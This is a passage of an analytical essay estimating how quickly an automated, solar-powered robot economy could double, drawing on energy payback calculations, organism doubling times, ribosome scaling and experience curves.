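The panel takes 4.08 MJ per square metre to make. Sunlight at a good site averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. At 25 percent efficiency, and after a fifth of the output is lost to dust, heat and wiring, the panel yields an average of 40 watts per square metre. It therefore generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours.

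The rest of the system takes much longer than the panels to pay back its energy. If the electricity has to travel 1,000 kilometres and be available day and night, the total payback time is 10.4 days. The panels account for 1.8 days, the cables and power converters for 6.6, and storage for 2.0. The storage is batteries that turn iron ore into iron as they charge and turn the iron to rust as they discharge. They return only about 55 percent of the energy stored in them, but their main ingredient is abundant and takes very little energy to prepare.

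| Transmission distance | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

Batteries shorten the energy payback time when electricity is sent over long distances, because they smooth its flow. Without them, a power line has to carry the midday peak and is idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal to deliver the same average power. Somewhere between 500 and 1,000 kilometres, the energy saved by building a smaller line begins to exceed the energy used to make the batteries.

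### Adding the factories

The 10.4-day figure includes the energy to make the panels, cables and batteries, but not the energy to build the factories that make them. As with Davidson and Hadshar's robot factories, fast growth leaves little time to spread that energy over the factories' output.

Binder calculates a breakeven time for each kind of plant, which is how long it must run before as much energy has passed through it as went into building it. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 million MJ to build. It makes 810 tonnes of metal a year, which takes about 62 million MJ, so the cell breaks even after about 16 days.

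If the economy grows at a rate of r per day, the average age of a plant is 1/r days. A plant with a breakeven time of b days then raises the energy cost of its product by a factor of 1 + br. If that product accounted for t days of the original payback time, it now accounts for t + tbr. Adding up all the products gives the full payback time:

E = 10.4 + 154r.

Here 10.4 is the sum of t over all processes, and 154 is the sum of t × b. Aluminium smelting contributes the most to both, about 3 of the 10.4 days and 46 of the 154. Factories for power electronics account for only 0.12 of the 10.4 days, but they take 151 days to break even, so they add 17 to the 154.

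The fastest possible growth rate is 1/E. Substituting the formula for E gives

154r² + 10.4r = 1.

The solution is r = 0.054 per day, which means the system doubles every 13 days. If the factories took no energy to build, it could double every 7 days.

#### Delays

Most manufacturing steps take less than a day, but refining copper and nickel takes a week, and a new solar field delivers no energy until the sun rises. Binder also assumes that most factories take two to three weeks to build, and that those that run hottest take up to five, because their linings would crack if they warmed up too quickly. These delays raise the doubling time from 13 days to 16.

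| Design | Doubling time with free factories | With factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transmission, no storage | 1 day | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| No transmission, with storage | 3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 9 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 7 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The design with no transmission or storage repays its energy six times as fast as the one with both, but the economy doubles less than twice as fast. Its factories work only in daylight, so the economy needs more of them. Once the payback time falls to a few days, further savings on panels and cables help much less than lighter factories would.

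Moving and storing materials between plants would slow growth further. If every link in the supply chain added 12 days, the fastest doubling time would still be about a month or less for all four designs.

### How reliable the estimate is

The least convincing assumption is that factories take only a few weeks to build. Robots might work much faster than people, but even the fastest-built large factories today take at least six months. If every plant takes six months to build, Binder's equation gives a doubling time of about 33 days instead of 16, assuming builders use the energy evenly over that period.

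The weights of the factories are also uncertain. Binder had the AI model Claude design the lightest plant that could carry out each of 36 processes for a year, then checked the ten most important processes against similar American industries. Relative to the energy passing through them, most of the new plants would take as much energy to build as today's or less, down to one-sixth as much. Two would take more. The trucks would take one-nineteenth as much, mainly because they would run around the clock.

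Binder then repeated the calculation with the equipment that American industries use now. Not counting delays, the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32. In the equation, this has the same effect as raising 154 to about 1,700. If those factories also took six months to build, the doubling time would be roughly two months. The 16-day figure is therefore sensitive to the equipment assumed, but the conclusion that the energy supply could double within a few months doesn't depend on the AI-generated factory designs.

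It does depend on the thin solar system, and nobody has built one. Philipps and Warmuth give a record laboratory efficiency of 26.9 percent for perovskite cells, and Binder cites 28 percent for cells with two perovskite layers. But according to the review of perovskite-silicon panels, low production speeds, faulty output and inconsistent quality still limit how many such cells manufacturers can make and how long the cells last.

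Less efficient panels would slow growth only a little. If the panels were half as efficient as Binder assumes, the economy would need twice as many, which would add a little under two days to the 10.4-day payback time. A shorter panel life would also matter little while growth was fast. In a system that doubled every 16 days, only about 7 percent of all the panels ever made would be more than two months old, so if panels failed at that age, the system would lose about 7 percent of its output.

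The batteries rely on a catalyst that must last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. If it failed, manufacturers could use simpler catalysts, and the batteries would return about 50 percent of the stored energy instead of 55, which would also be a fairly small loss.

Materials for the perovskite layers are a bigger problem. To supply 18 terawatts, roughly what the world uses today, the panels would need 60,000 tonnes of caesium and 1.6 million tonnes of iodine. Known reserves are at most 190,000 tonnes of caesium and 6.3 million tonnes of iodine. Caesium would run out at about 60 terawatts and iodine at about 70, both less than two doublings above today's energy use. Panels that last only a year make the shortage worse unless robots can recover both elements from old panels.

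Iodine is plentiful in seawater, though extracting it from there would cost more. Caesium would be harder to get from other sources, but Binder thinks engineers could design perovskite cells without it. If those cells were less efficient or wore out sooner, the effect on the payback time would probably be small, for the same reasons as before. The shortage is therefore a good reason to doubt this particular design, but it doesn't show that solar power's energy payback time must be as long as a year.

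### When energy stops being the limit

Faster energy payback can speed up the economy only until something else limits growth. Binder tested this by making energy free in the model of American industry. The maximum growth rate rose from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, which means doubling every five and a half months. The economy would still need as much equipment as before to make machine tools, steel and other capital goods with today's methods.

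A solar power system that doubled every two months would have a growth rate of 4.2 a year, nearly three times the rate industry could reach with free energy. Shortening its doubling time to 16 days would therefore help little until the rest of industry became much faster. Today's panels, however, would limit a fully solar-powered economy to a growth rate of 0.48 a year, so replacing them would help a lot.

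Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with a much faster-growing energy supply. Vehicles, robots and chips are harder to judge because they have longer supply chains and need more advanced manufacturing. We can't estimate how fast factories could make them just by adding up the energy in their materials.

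## How fast organisms double and what that shows about machines

Living organisms already use materials and energy to make complete copies of themselves, including the equipment needed to make further copies, as a robot economy would have to do. Many double in days, and some in minutes. Forecasters use these examples to argue that machines might eventually double as fast.

Kokotajlo and colleagues base their estimate of a few weeks on plants and insects, and mention that bacteria reproduce in hours. Davidson and Hadshar look for organisms that double quickly and might be capable enough to rebuild an economy. Bacteria are probably too simple. Fruit flies have brains, and their population can double in about a day, but a fly is weak and nobody can program it to do arbitrary tasks. The rat is therefore the most cautious example, doubling in about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar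 base their estimate of days or weeks on these two animals.

Fast-growing organisms prove that the laws of physics allow matter to copy itself in a day. The much stronger conclusion that robots able to run mines, steelworks and chip plants will someday double that fast follows only if organisms do comparable work with comparable materials. The comparison therefore depends on what organisms eat, how big they are and what they make.

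Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, estimate how fast a self-copying system could double by imagining a cell in which every protein builds a copy of itself. The doubling time is then the number of chemical bonds in the protein multiplied by the time each bond takes to form, which depends on how often molecules meet and on the energy barrier they must overcome to react. With 7,400 bonds and a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, the doubling time is 480 seconds, close to the roughly 600 seconds the fastest known bacterium needs. But a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts gives 10 seconds, and one of 1 electronvolt gives over 3,000 years. The calculation therefore fits the fastest bacteria but can't set a useful limit for other kinds of machinery.

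Thermodynamics doesn't set a limit on how fast organisms can double either. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) derived the least heat that a self-copying system must give off. The growth rate enters the formula only through a logarithm, so copying ten times as fast adds negligible heat for anything as large as a cell. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) argues that the formula doesn't limit growth rates at all. The formula applies only if organisms turn back into exactly the ingredients they came from, at a fixed rate per organism, and Kolchinsky shows that a growing population can't do this without breaking the laws of thermodynamics.

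### Measured doubling times

| Organism | Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrio natriegens, a salt-marsh bacterium | Rich broth | 9.4 minutes |
| E. coli, a gut bacterium | Rich broth | 20 to 25 minutes |
| Archaea that live on ammonia | Varied | A day to several months |
| Bacteria in the deep-sea crust | Natural | Years |
| Duckweed, a floating plant | Best conditions | 1 to 2 days |
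| Duckweed, 40 Iranian strains | Laboratory | 1.5 to 7 days |
| Duckweed, four Thai species | Laboratory | 4 to 14 days |
| Two-spotted ladybirds | Laboratory diets | 1.9 to 2.1 days |
| House flies from five dairies | Laboratory | 3.7 to 5.9 days |

Forecasters who assume bacteria take hours to double are cautious about the fastest ones. *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens* reports the record doubling time, 9.4 minutes, but *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* notes that the bacterium sustains such rates only briefly and mainly in rich broth. The slow microbes in the table, which Mehta and Kondev mention, are just as much a product of evolution. They live where energy is scarce, and being tiny doesn't help them grow quickly there.

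Duckweed is a useful comparison because it makes its own solar collectors. *Comparative Transcriptomic and Physiological Profiling Reveals Species-Associated Differences Across Five Duckweed Species* gives the figure for the best conditions. Ordinary strains are slower. In *DNA barcoding and biomass accumulation rates of native Iranian duckweed species*, fresh weight grew at an average rate of 0.301 a day, which doubles it every 2.3 days. The slowest species in *Growth Variation Among Thai Duckweed Species Under Axenic Conditions* took two weeks to double its number of colonies and four weeks to double its area. A doubling time of weeks is therefore a fair estimate for some duckweed but too long for the rest.

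### From births and deaths to a growth rate

Davidson and Hadshar calculate that a fruit-fly population could double every 1.2 days. A fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. One male and one female could therefore become 202 flies in eight days, which is 6.7 doublings.

This counts a single day's eggs and assumes that every egg survives. Biologists use the Euler-Lotka equation to include births and deaths at every age:

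∑ l(x) × m(x) × e^(−rx) = 1.

Here l(x) is the share of females that survive to age x, m(x) is the number of daughters each has at that age, and r is the growth rate. The sum runs over all ages. The equation includes e^(−rx) because females aged x were born x days ago, when the population was smaller and produced fewer young. The daughters of females of all ages must add up to today's female births. *Threshold temperatures and thermal requirements of black soldier fly Hermetia illucens* uses this equation to find how fast an insect suitable for mass production multiplies at different temperatures.

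Suppose that a female fly has 50 daughters a day from day 8 onwards and that no fly ever dies. The equation becomes

50 × e^(−8r)/(1 − e^(−r)) = 1.

The solution is r = 0.59 a day, so the population doubles every 1.2 days, the same as in the shorter calculation. Later eggs make little difference, since the population would still double in 1.4 days if each female laid eggs for only one day.

The lag formula for robots is a special case of the Euler-Lotka equation. A machine that never wears out and makes 1/P new machines a day from age L onwards gives r × e^(rL) = 1/P. For the ideal fly, P is 29 minutes and L is 8 days. If new flies could lay eggs immediately, the population would double every 20 minutes, so nearly all of the 1.2 days comes from the wait to grow up. Halving the number of daughters raises the doubling time only to 1.3 days, while doubling the wait to 16 days raises it to 2.1.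 (The 29 minutes is the time to lay an egg, not to build a fly. The larva puts on most of the weight itself, by eating.)

Real insects have far fewer young than an ideal female, which would have about 1,650 daughters in a 40-day life. *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table* followed house flies from five Saudi dairies and found averages of 33 to 89 offspring per fly, generation times of 24 to 30 days and doubling times of 3.7 to 5.9 days. The ladybirds in *Two-Spotted Ladybeetle Adalia bipunctata L.* had 86 to 150 offspring and a generation time of about two weeks, so their numbers doubled in about two days. These doubling times are two to five times the ideal figure for fruit flies, but they are still measured in days, as the argument requires.

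The six-week figure for rats comes from an Indian school textbook, but it is easy to check. Suppose a female has her first litter at 11 weeks and then four daughters every four weeks, which is realistic for laboratory rats. With no deaths, the equation gives a doubling time of just under four weeks. If half the young die, it rises to about five weeks, so six weeks is a reasonable figure for rats with plenty of food.

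### What organisms are fed

The fastest doubling times all depend on nutrient-rich food. Rich broth contains ready-made amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so bacteria don't have to make them. *The metabolic potential of Escherichia coli BL21 in defined and rich medium* reports that the enzymes for making amino acids are almost absent from E. coli that grows quickly in such broth. When E. coli has only sugar and minerals, it also has to build and run those enzymes, and it grows more slowly.

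Researchers have grown E. coli on much simpler materials than that, which makes it possible to compare feedstocks within one species:

| What E. coli lives on | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Rich broth | 20 to 25 minutes |
| Glucose and minerals | about 70 minutes |
| Succinate and minerals | 103 minutes |
| Formate and minerals (engineered strain) | about 4.5 hours |
| Carbon dioxide, with formate for energy (engineered strain) | 18 hours |

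The glucose figure is calculated from a growth rate in *Estimating Total Quantitative Protein Content in Escherichia coli, Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. *Quantification of Ploidy in Proteobacteria Revealed the Existence of Monoploid, (Mero-)Oligoploid* reports doubling times of 25 minutes in broth and 103 minutes in succinate, a simple organic acid. Doubling therefore took about four times as long when the cells had to make everything from a single simple food.

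A computer model of a minimal cell gives a similar result. In *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems*, the shortest possible doubling time is about 16 minutes when the cell receives all its building blocks, and more than twice as long when it has to make them. Each added component or longer chain of enzymes lengthens this minimum, because the cell has to copy the extra parts too.

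Carbon dioxide is a far poorer starting material. Gleizer, Ben-Nissan and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion of Escherichia coli to Generate All Biomass Carbon from CO2*, gave E. coli the enzymes that plants use to turn carbon dioxide into sugar, then kept the bacteria short of sugar. After about 200 days, some could grow without any. They took 18 hours to double, about 50 times as long as E. coli in broth, even though they were supplied with formate, a simple one-carbon compound, for energy.

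Part of this slowness comes from poor adaptation. Other researchers built a strain that gets both its carbon and its energy from formate, then cut its doubling time from more than 6 hours to about 4.5 by giving it a faster enzyme and selecting the quickest-growing cells (*Fast growth and high-titer bioproduction from renewable formate via metal-dependent formate dehydrogenase*). That is close to the fastest growth on formate recorded in nature, so even organisms that evolved to live on formate take more than ten times as long to double as E. coli does in broth.

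Su, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Solar-Powered Growth of Autotrophic Escherichia coli Using Photoelectrochemistry*, made the formate with sunlight. They put bacteria that live on carbon dioxide into the same vessel as an artificial leaf. Each worked well alone, but when they were combined, the bacterial population shrank at first. The leaf produced too little oxygen, and the researchers had left out trace minerals that the bacteria need because these would have disabled the leaf's enzyme. After they added minerals and oxygen, the population's density doubled once, from 0.02 to 0.04.

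Algae copy themselves in under a day using light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. They are the best natural example of a self-sufficient solar-powered copier, and much better evidence that machines could double quickly than bacteria in broth are. Bacteria in broth have little closure, much like a factory that buys most of its parts.

Even algae have an easy feedstock by industrial standards, because air and water bring every ingredient to the cell's surface already separated into small molecules. A robot economy has to dig up rock, carry it to a smelter and remove nearly all the unwanted material.

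### Ribosomes as capital goods

A living cell also has machines that make machines. Ribosomes make all of a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. According to *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate*, an E. coli ribosome contains 55 proteins with about 7,400 amino acids in total, and it can join about 21 amino acids a second. Its payback time, the time it needs to make its own set of proteins, is therefore about 6 minutes.

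*Gene expression in growing cells* describes this with a simple equation:

dR/dt = k × Φ × R.

R is the number of ribosomes, k is the number of sets of ribosomal proteins a ribosome can make per minute (about one-sixth), and Φ is the share of ribosomes making new ribosomes. If every ribosome made new ribosomes, Φ would be 1 and the number of ribosomes would double every 0.693 × 6 minutes, or about 4 minutes. Biologists usually give the limit as 6 minutes, which treats the payback time as the doubling time.

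Real E. coli takes 20 minutes at best because a cell also needs membranes, enzymes, DNA and much else, and ribosomes have to make the proteins for all of it. By the equation, a cell that doubles every 20 minutes needs only about a fifth of its ribosomes to make new ribosomes, which leaves the rest free to make other proteins. As in an industrial economy, the payback time of one kind of machine only sets an upper limit on how fast the whole can grow.

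Cells also shift their production as conditions change, much as Binder's economy makes more machinery when it grows quickly. With better food, ribosomes make up a larger share of a bacterium's protein, according to *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost*. *Integrated control of bacterial growth and stress response by (p)ppGpp* finds that E. coli in poorer food makes fewer ribosomes and more of the enzymes that produce amino acids. Vibrio natriegens seems to have evolved for rich food. *Is faster always better?* reports that it has at least 13 sets of genes for ribosomal RNA, the other main component of ribosomes, compared with 7 in E. coli.

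Cells that live on light, such as cyanobacteria, may face a stricter version of this trade-off. *Systems and Photosystems* proposes that the amount of protein that fits inside the cell limits the growth of cyanobacteria. Protein that captures light would then take up room that ribosomes could have used.

Even ribosomes have a lag, because after a cell has made their proteins, the parts take time to assemble into a working ribosome. *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018) estimates this lag at about 6 minutes in cells that double every 21 minutes. Older ribosomes start on the next batch in the meantime, so the delay lengthens each doubling by less than 6 minutes. By the lag formula, a cell can make up for the delay by raising the share of its ribosomes that work on new ones from 19 to 24 percent.

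### Why larger organisms double more slowly

A bacterium copies itself in less than an hour, a fly in a week or so, and a rat in months. Freitas and Merkle collected copying times for 126 species and 9 artificial systems, most of them only proposals, and fitted the formula

t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4),

where t is the copying time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. Something 10,000 times as heavy takes ten times as long to copy itself. A one-kilogram system takes about seven months.

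The usual explanation is that larger animals take in less energy for their weight. Energy intake rises with M^(3/4), while the energy needed to build a new body rises with M, so the time needed to build one rises with M^(1/4). Biologists attribute the intake rule to the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that carry food and oxygen around a large body. Machines without such networks might follow a different rule. Freitas and Merkle note that the performance of engines and electric motors scales with M^(1/3). If copying time scaled the same way, cutting it tenfold would require cutting mass a thousandfold.

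The formula gives the time between generations, not the doubling time. For a 300-gram rat it gives about five months, but rat populations double in about six weeks because rats have large litters.

| Self-copying system | Mass | Time from the formula | Actual or proposed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E. coli | 10^−15 kg | 53 minutes | 20 minutes or more |
| Fruit fly | 1 milligram | 6.5 days | 7 days from egg to adult |
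| Lackner and Wendt's desert robots | 20 kg | 14 months | 4 to 5 months |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tons | 10 years | 1 year |
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tons | 15 years | 54 years |

Freitas and Merkle say the three machine designs all lie close to the line, which is true on a chart that covers nearly 20 powers of ten in mass. But the lunar factory doubles ten times as fast as the formula predicts, and the probe takes nearly four times as long. Differences that large matter when predicting whether robots will double in months or decades. Nobody has built any of the three machines, so they are weak evidence that machines follow the same law.

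It is also unclear what mass to use for an economy. A ton of flies doubles as quickly as a single pair, because each pair can reproduce without the rest. The relevant mass is that of the smallest group that can copy itself, which may be very large for industry. If we treated Tesla's Shanghai plant as one organism of 590,000 tons, the formula would give a copying time of 88 years, but the plant makes its own weight in cars in about five months. So large factories can process material much faster for their weight than large animals can.

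The law is better evidence for a narrower claim, that engineers could speed up copying by making the smallest self-copying unit smaller. Davidson and Hadshar expect small machines to be faster partly because they have more surface for their volume and can absorb material more quickly. Freitas and Merkle think that copying times of around 1,000 seconds would require machines built on the scale of molecules. But size isn't the only factor. A simple LEGO robot copies itself far faster than expected for its weight because it only has to put together a few ready-made parts.

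### What organisms do not make

Organisms build themselves mostly from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, in water and at mild temperatures. They can make hard materials such as bone, shell and wood. But no organism smelts iron, refines silicon to the purity that chips need, or grows a copper cable hundreds of kilometres long. Industrial economies need a lot of equipment and energy to make these products.

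*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares algae to tiny solar-powered factories and ribosomes to universal 3D printers. It adds that proteins can build structures out of other materials. This is a good reason to think that an engineer who could design proteins freely could make much more than nature does. But ribosomes make only proteins, and how fast proteins could build a chip plant, or a substitute for one, depends on machinery that no organism has.

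Living matter also takes little energy to make. By Mehta and Kondev's figures, microbes use about 10 MJ to produce a kilogram of dry mass. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 54 MJ, and making a kilogram of finished industrial equipment takes roughly 100 MJ.

The larger difference is how quickly organisms take in energy. E. coli has to take in nearly 6 kilowatts per kilogram of dry mass to double every 20 minutes at 10 MJ per kilogram. Industrial equipment generates or uses roughly 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. Machines that took 100 MJ per kilogram to make and doubled every day would need about 800 watts per kilogram, all of it used to make more machines. They would have to be far more powerful for their weight than today's equipment, or take far less energy to make. Binder's thin plastic solar panel does both in theory, but nobody has a comparable design for a steel press or a chip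 plant.

### Whether evolution's best is a limit

Davidson and Hadshar originally called days or weeks an upper bound on how fast robots could double. A reader objected that this was like treating a cheetah's top speed as a limit for robots. The reader argued that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, so organisms should set a lower bound on the speed of machines. Davidson agreed in the comments that "upper bound" was wrong, since engineers might do much better than evolution. But he didn't accept that the figure was a lower bound either, because fruit flies may be unable to rebuild an economy, and machines that can might be slower.

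Freitas and Merkle regard the performance of organisms as the minimum to expect from future self-copying machines, and think molecular machines could be 10 to 100 times as efficient as organisms of the same size. However, the one molecular assembler they plot, a theoretical design of their own, would take at least 1,000 times as long to copy itself as an organism of its size.

Evolution has handicaps that engineers would not. An animal has to find food, fight off disease and escape predators, while a robot in a guarded factory does not. *Flowering and Seed Production across the Lemnaceae* (Fourounjian, Slovin and Messing, 2021) attributes duckweed's speed partly to avoiding a similar burden. Most plants have to make seeds, but duckweed rarely flowers and instead stays in a juvenile state and keeps budding.

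Kokotajlo and colleagues mention another handicap of organisms. An organism has to carry everything it needs to reproduce, whereas an economy can divide the work among specialised factories and vehicles. Specialisation makes each machine faster, but it also means that no machine can copy itself without all the others, so the smallest self-copying unit is the whole economy.

The cheetah comparison has the same weakness. A car easily outruns a cheetah, but it needs roads, refineries and a car factory, while a cheetah needs only prey. Engineers have beaten evolution at many single tasks by relying on a lot of outside equipment, but in self-copying that equipment has to double too. Organisms therefore give a good lower bound on how fast some kind of matter can copy itself, but neither a lower nor an upper bound on how fast an industry can.

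### Building large machines from insect-sized units

One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note proposed a way to combine the speed of small organisms with the strength of large ones. AI would design fly-sized creatures that double every two days. Once there were enough, they would merge into large biological robots, in a process like a caterpillar's metamorphosis. The robots would then build ordinary mines and factories. Growing from 1,000 creatures of one milligram each to enough mass for 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms each would take about 50 doublings, or 100 days, and the merging would take some weeks more.

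The arithmetic is right, and slower doubling would not change the result much. If the creatures doubled every four days, like the house flies from the better dairies, they would need 200 days instead of 100. Food would be a bigger problem. The finished robots would weigh a billion tonnes in total, so half a billion tonnes of new flies would have to grow in the last two days. They would eat more than that, since animals turn only part of their food into body mass. The 100-day estimate therefore assumes that someone has already grown the feedstock.

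Davidson doubted the merging step. Metamorphosis rearranges the body of one animal, and he asked whether millions of separate animals ever combine into a larger one. Larger and more sophisticated organisms consistently take longer to reproduce, and he thought it unclear whether a designer could avoid this. He also asked how such creatures would learn to do whatever work the economy needed, since their designers might not be able to encode all that behaviour in DNA.

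Another commenter thought that designing such an organism would take a superhuman understanding of biology, and that an AI with that understanding would no longer need an industrial explosion. The first reader replied that good simulations and plenty of computing time might be enough. The reader added that biological robots avoid some of the usual objections to nanotechnology, because the basic machinery already works in animals.

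Animals show that cells can build strong, agile bodies, and Davidson granted some chance that small-scale biotechnology could arrive before self-copying robots. But there is no natural example of the merging step, and we can't estimate how long it would take from the growth of ordinary flies. Even if merging worked, the biological robots would only be a workforce, and would still have to build the mines and chip plants.

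### Algae that feed floating factories

The fastest doubling time in Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecast is half a day, for a new kind of indigestible alga that could cover the oceans in two months. Specially designed predators would eat the algae and turn them into more useful products, which floating factories would use to make rockets and more floating factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. Fears of artificial organisms that outgrow natural ones go back decades. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* quotes the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's warning that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen.

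At two doublings a day, algae could in theory cover the oceans within two months. A cell a hundredth of a millimetre across would need about 82 doublings, which would take 41 days. But algae in the middle of a patch have no room to double, and another reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note observed that spreading outwards is always slower than exponential growth. To cross 10,000 kilometres in two months, the algae would have to drift at about 2 metres a second, faster than nearly all ocean currents, so ships or aircraft would have to seed them in many places. In much of the open ocean, they would also run short of nitrogen, phosphorus or iron.

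Limited sunlight would end the exponential growth fairly early. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, photosynthesis captures 5 percent of it (the best on Earth, according to one of the commenters), and a kilogram of dry algae stores about 20 MJ, a square metre of sea can grow about 43 grams of dry algae a day. The algae can therefore double twice a day only until they weigh about 30 grams per square metre, and after that they grow by a fixed amount each day. Over the whole ocean, that would still come to some 15 billion tonnes a day if machines supplied enough nutrients.

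Controlling the algae might be harder than growing them. The same commenter argued that an organism which makes products on demand spends energy on them, so mutants that stopped would outgrow the rest. If one cell in a million is such a mutant, and making the products reduces the algae's growth rate by a tenth, the mutants equal the other cells in number after about 100 days. If it reduces the rate by half, they do so after 20. The commenter thought that if a designer tried to prevent mutations altogether, natural predators and parasites would evolve to attack the algae, which could not adapt. Freitas and Merkle likewise warn that small replicators are especially likely to evolve, because they can produce and test new variants up to a million times faster than large ones.

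The algae would double twice a day, but the factories might not. Algae could supply carbon compounds and energy, which would help a great deal with fuel and plastics. But to make rockets or copies of themselves, the factories would still need metals, chips and machine tools, and seawater contains most metals only in minute amounts. Unless engineers found carbon-based substitutes for all these inputs, the factories would double only as fast as their slowest essential supplier.

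## Whether learning could shorten doublings from a year to days

Binder expects the first doublings of an automated economy to take about a year, as do Davidson and Hadshar. Some organisms double in days, but this doesn't show how industry could reach that speed. Davidson and Hadshar argue that industry could get there through practice, because robots become cheaper to make as an economy makes more of them, which lets their number grow faster.

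### Experience curves

An experience curve is a plot of a product's unit cost against its cumulative production, the number of units ever made. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) reserves the name "Wright's law" for curves of this particular shape, since a real curve need not have it. As a formula,

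c = c₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−1/k),

where Z is cumulative production, c₀ is the cost when production stood at Z₀, and k is the number of doublings that halve the cost. If k is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by 21 percent, and a thousandfold rise in production cuts it tenfold. Todd's forecast for the price of humanoids has the same slope.

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected figures for other products:

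| Product or sector | Doublings that halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50 percent |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50 percent |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29 percent |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29 percent |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21 percent |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 97 percent |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29 percent |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 | 50 percent |

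They conclude that costs will probably halve after one to five doublings. They treat chips as an outlier. ARK Invest doesn't provide its raw data.

The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy come from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which counts doublings of research spending instead of production. To apply them to robots, Davidson and Hadshar assume that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. This assumption seems reasonable while doublings take a year, but less so once they take a day.

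### A billion times as many robots

Davidson and Hadshar use the rule that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. They apply it to estimate how short doublings could become before robots ran out of energy. They reason that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or 10^16 watts, could run 10^14 humanoids at 100 watts each, the power a human body uses. People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far, so production could rise by nine orders of magnitude, or about 30 doublings.

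If the cost halves every three doublings, 30 doublings would halve it ten times and cut the doubling time about a thousandfold, from a year to 9 hours. If the cost halves every five doublings, the doubling time would fall to about 6 days. If it halves every doubling, the doubling time would fall to less than a second, which no physical factory could achieve, so the formula must fail somewhere before then.

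The count of 30 doublings depends on starting with humanoids, which are new and rare. Steelworks, machine tools and power stations would have to double too, and many of them already exist. The world now uses roughly 18 terawatts, so an economy that used energy as it does today could grow only about 550-fold, or nine doublings, before it reached 10^16 watts. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, nine doublings would shorten it from a year to about six weeks.

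Many of the 30 doublings would also come before robots made up much of the workforce. Going from 100,000 humanoids to 100 million takes ten doublings. Under the formula, the doubling time would by then have fallen to about five weeks, although the steelworks and power stations might have hardly changed.

### How long all the doublings would take

If the estimate is right, the slow doublings at the start account for most of the waiting. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every k doublings. The first k doublings take k years, the next k take half as long, and so on:

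k + k/2 + k/4 + … = 2k years.

However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds 2k years.

| Doublings that halve the cost | Longest total time | Growth in production before doublings take under a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | 6 years | about 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 10 years | about a billionfold |

If costs halve every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, and the last 21 of the 30 take less than nine months in total. If costs fell continuously instead of in steps, the limit on the total time would be 1.44k years, where k is the number of doublings per halving. That is 1.4, 4.3 and 7.2 years for k = 1, 3 and 5.

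These totals are proportional to the first doubling time, so if that were two years, they would be 4, 12 and 20 years. They also assume that robot owners reinvest everything. Davidson noted in the comments that at today's rate of reinvestment, about a fifth of output, doublings would take five times as long. The original totals would then become 10, 30 and 50 years.

### Whether the curves extend that far

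Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law on 62 technologies. The first four rows in Davidson and Hadshar's table come from their data. For each technology, they used the early years of data to forecast the later ones, and Wright's law did slightly better than the alternatives. But the records cover only 10 to 39 years. Production of solar panels was doubling about every three years, and at that pace 39 years would contain only 13 doublings, while 30 doublings would take 90 years.

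Forecast errors also grow the further ahead one looks. Nagy and colleagues used a time trend to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels. From data ending in 2009, they expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error of about a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an error of about a factor of five.

Some technologies don't get cheaper at all. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) point out in *The structure of technological learning* that nuclear reactors have become more expensive worldwide as countries built more of them, although South Korea reduced its costs. Robots are more like solar panels than reactors, because factories can make them in large numbers. But the power stations and chip plants in a robot economy may be more like reactors.

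### Production, time and research

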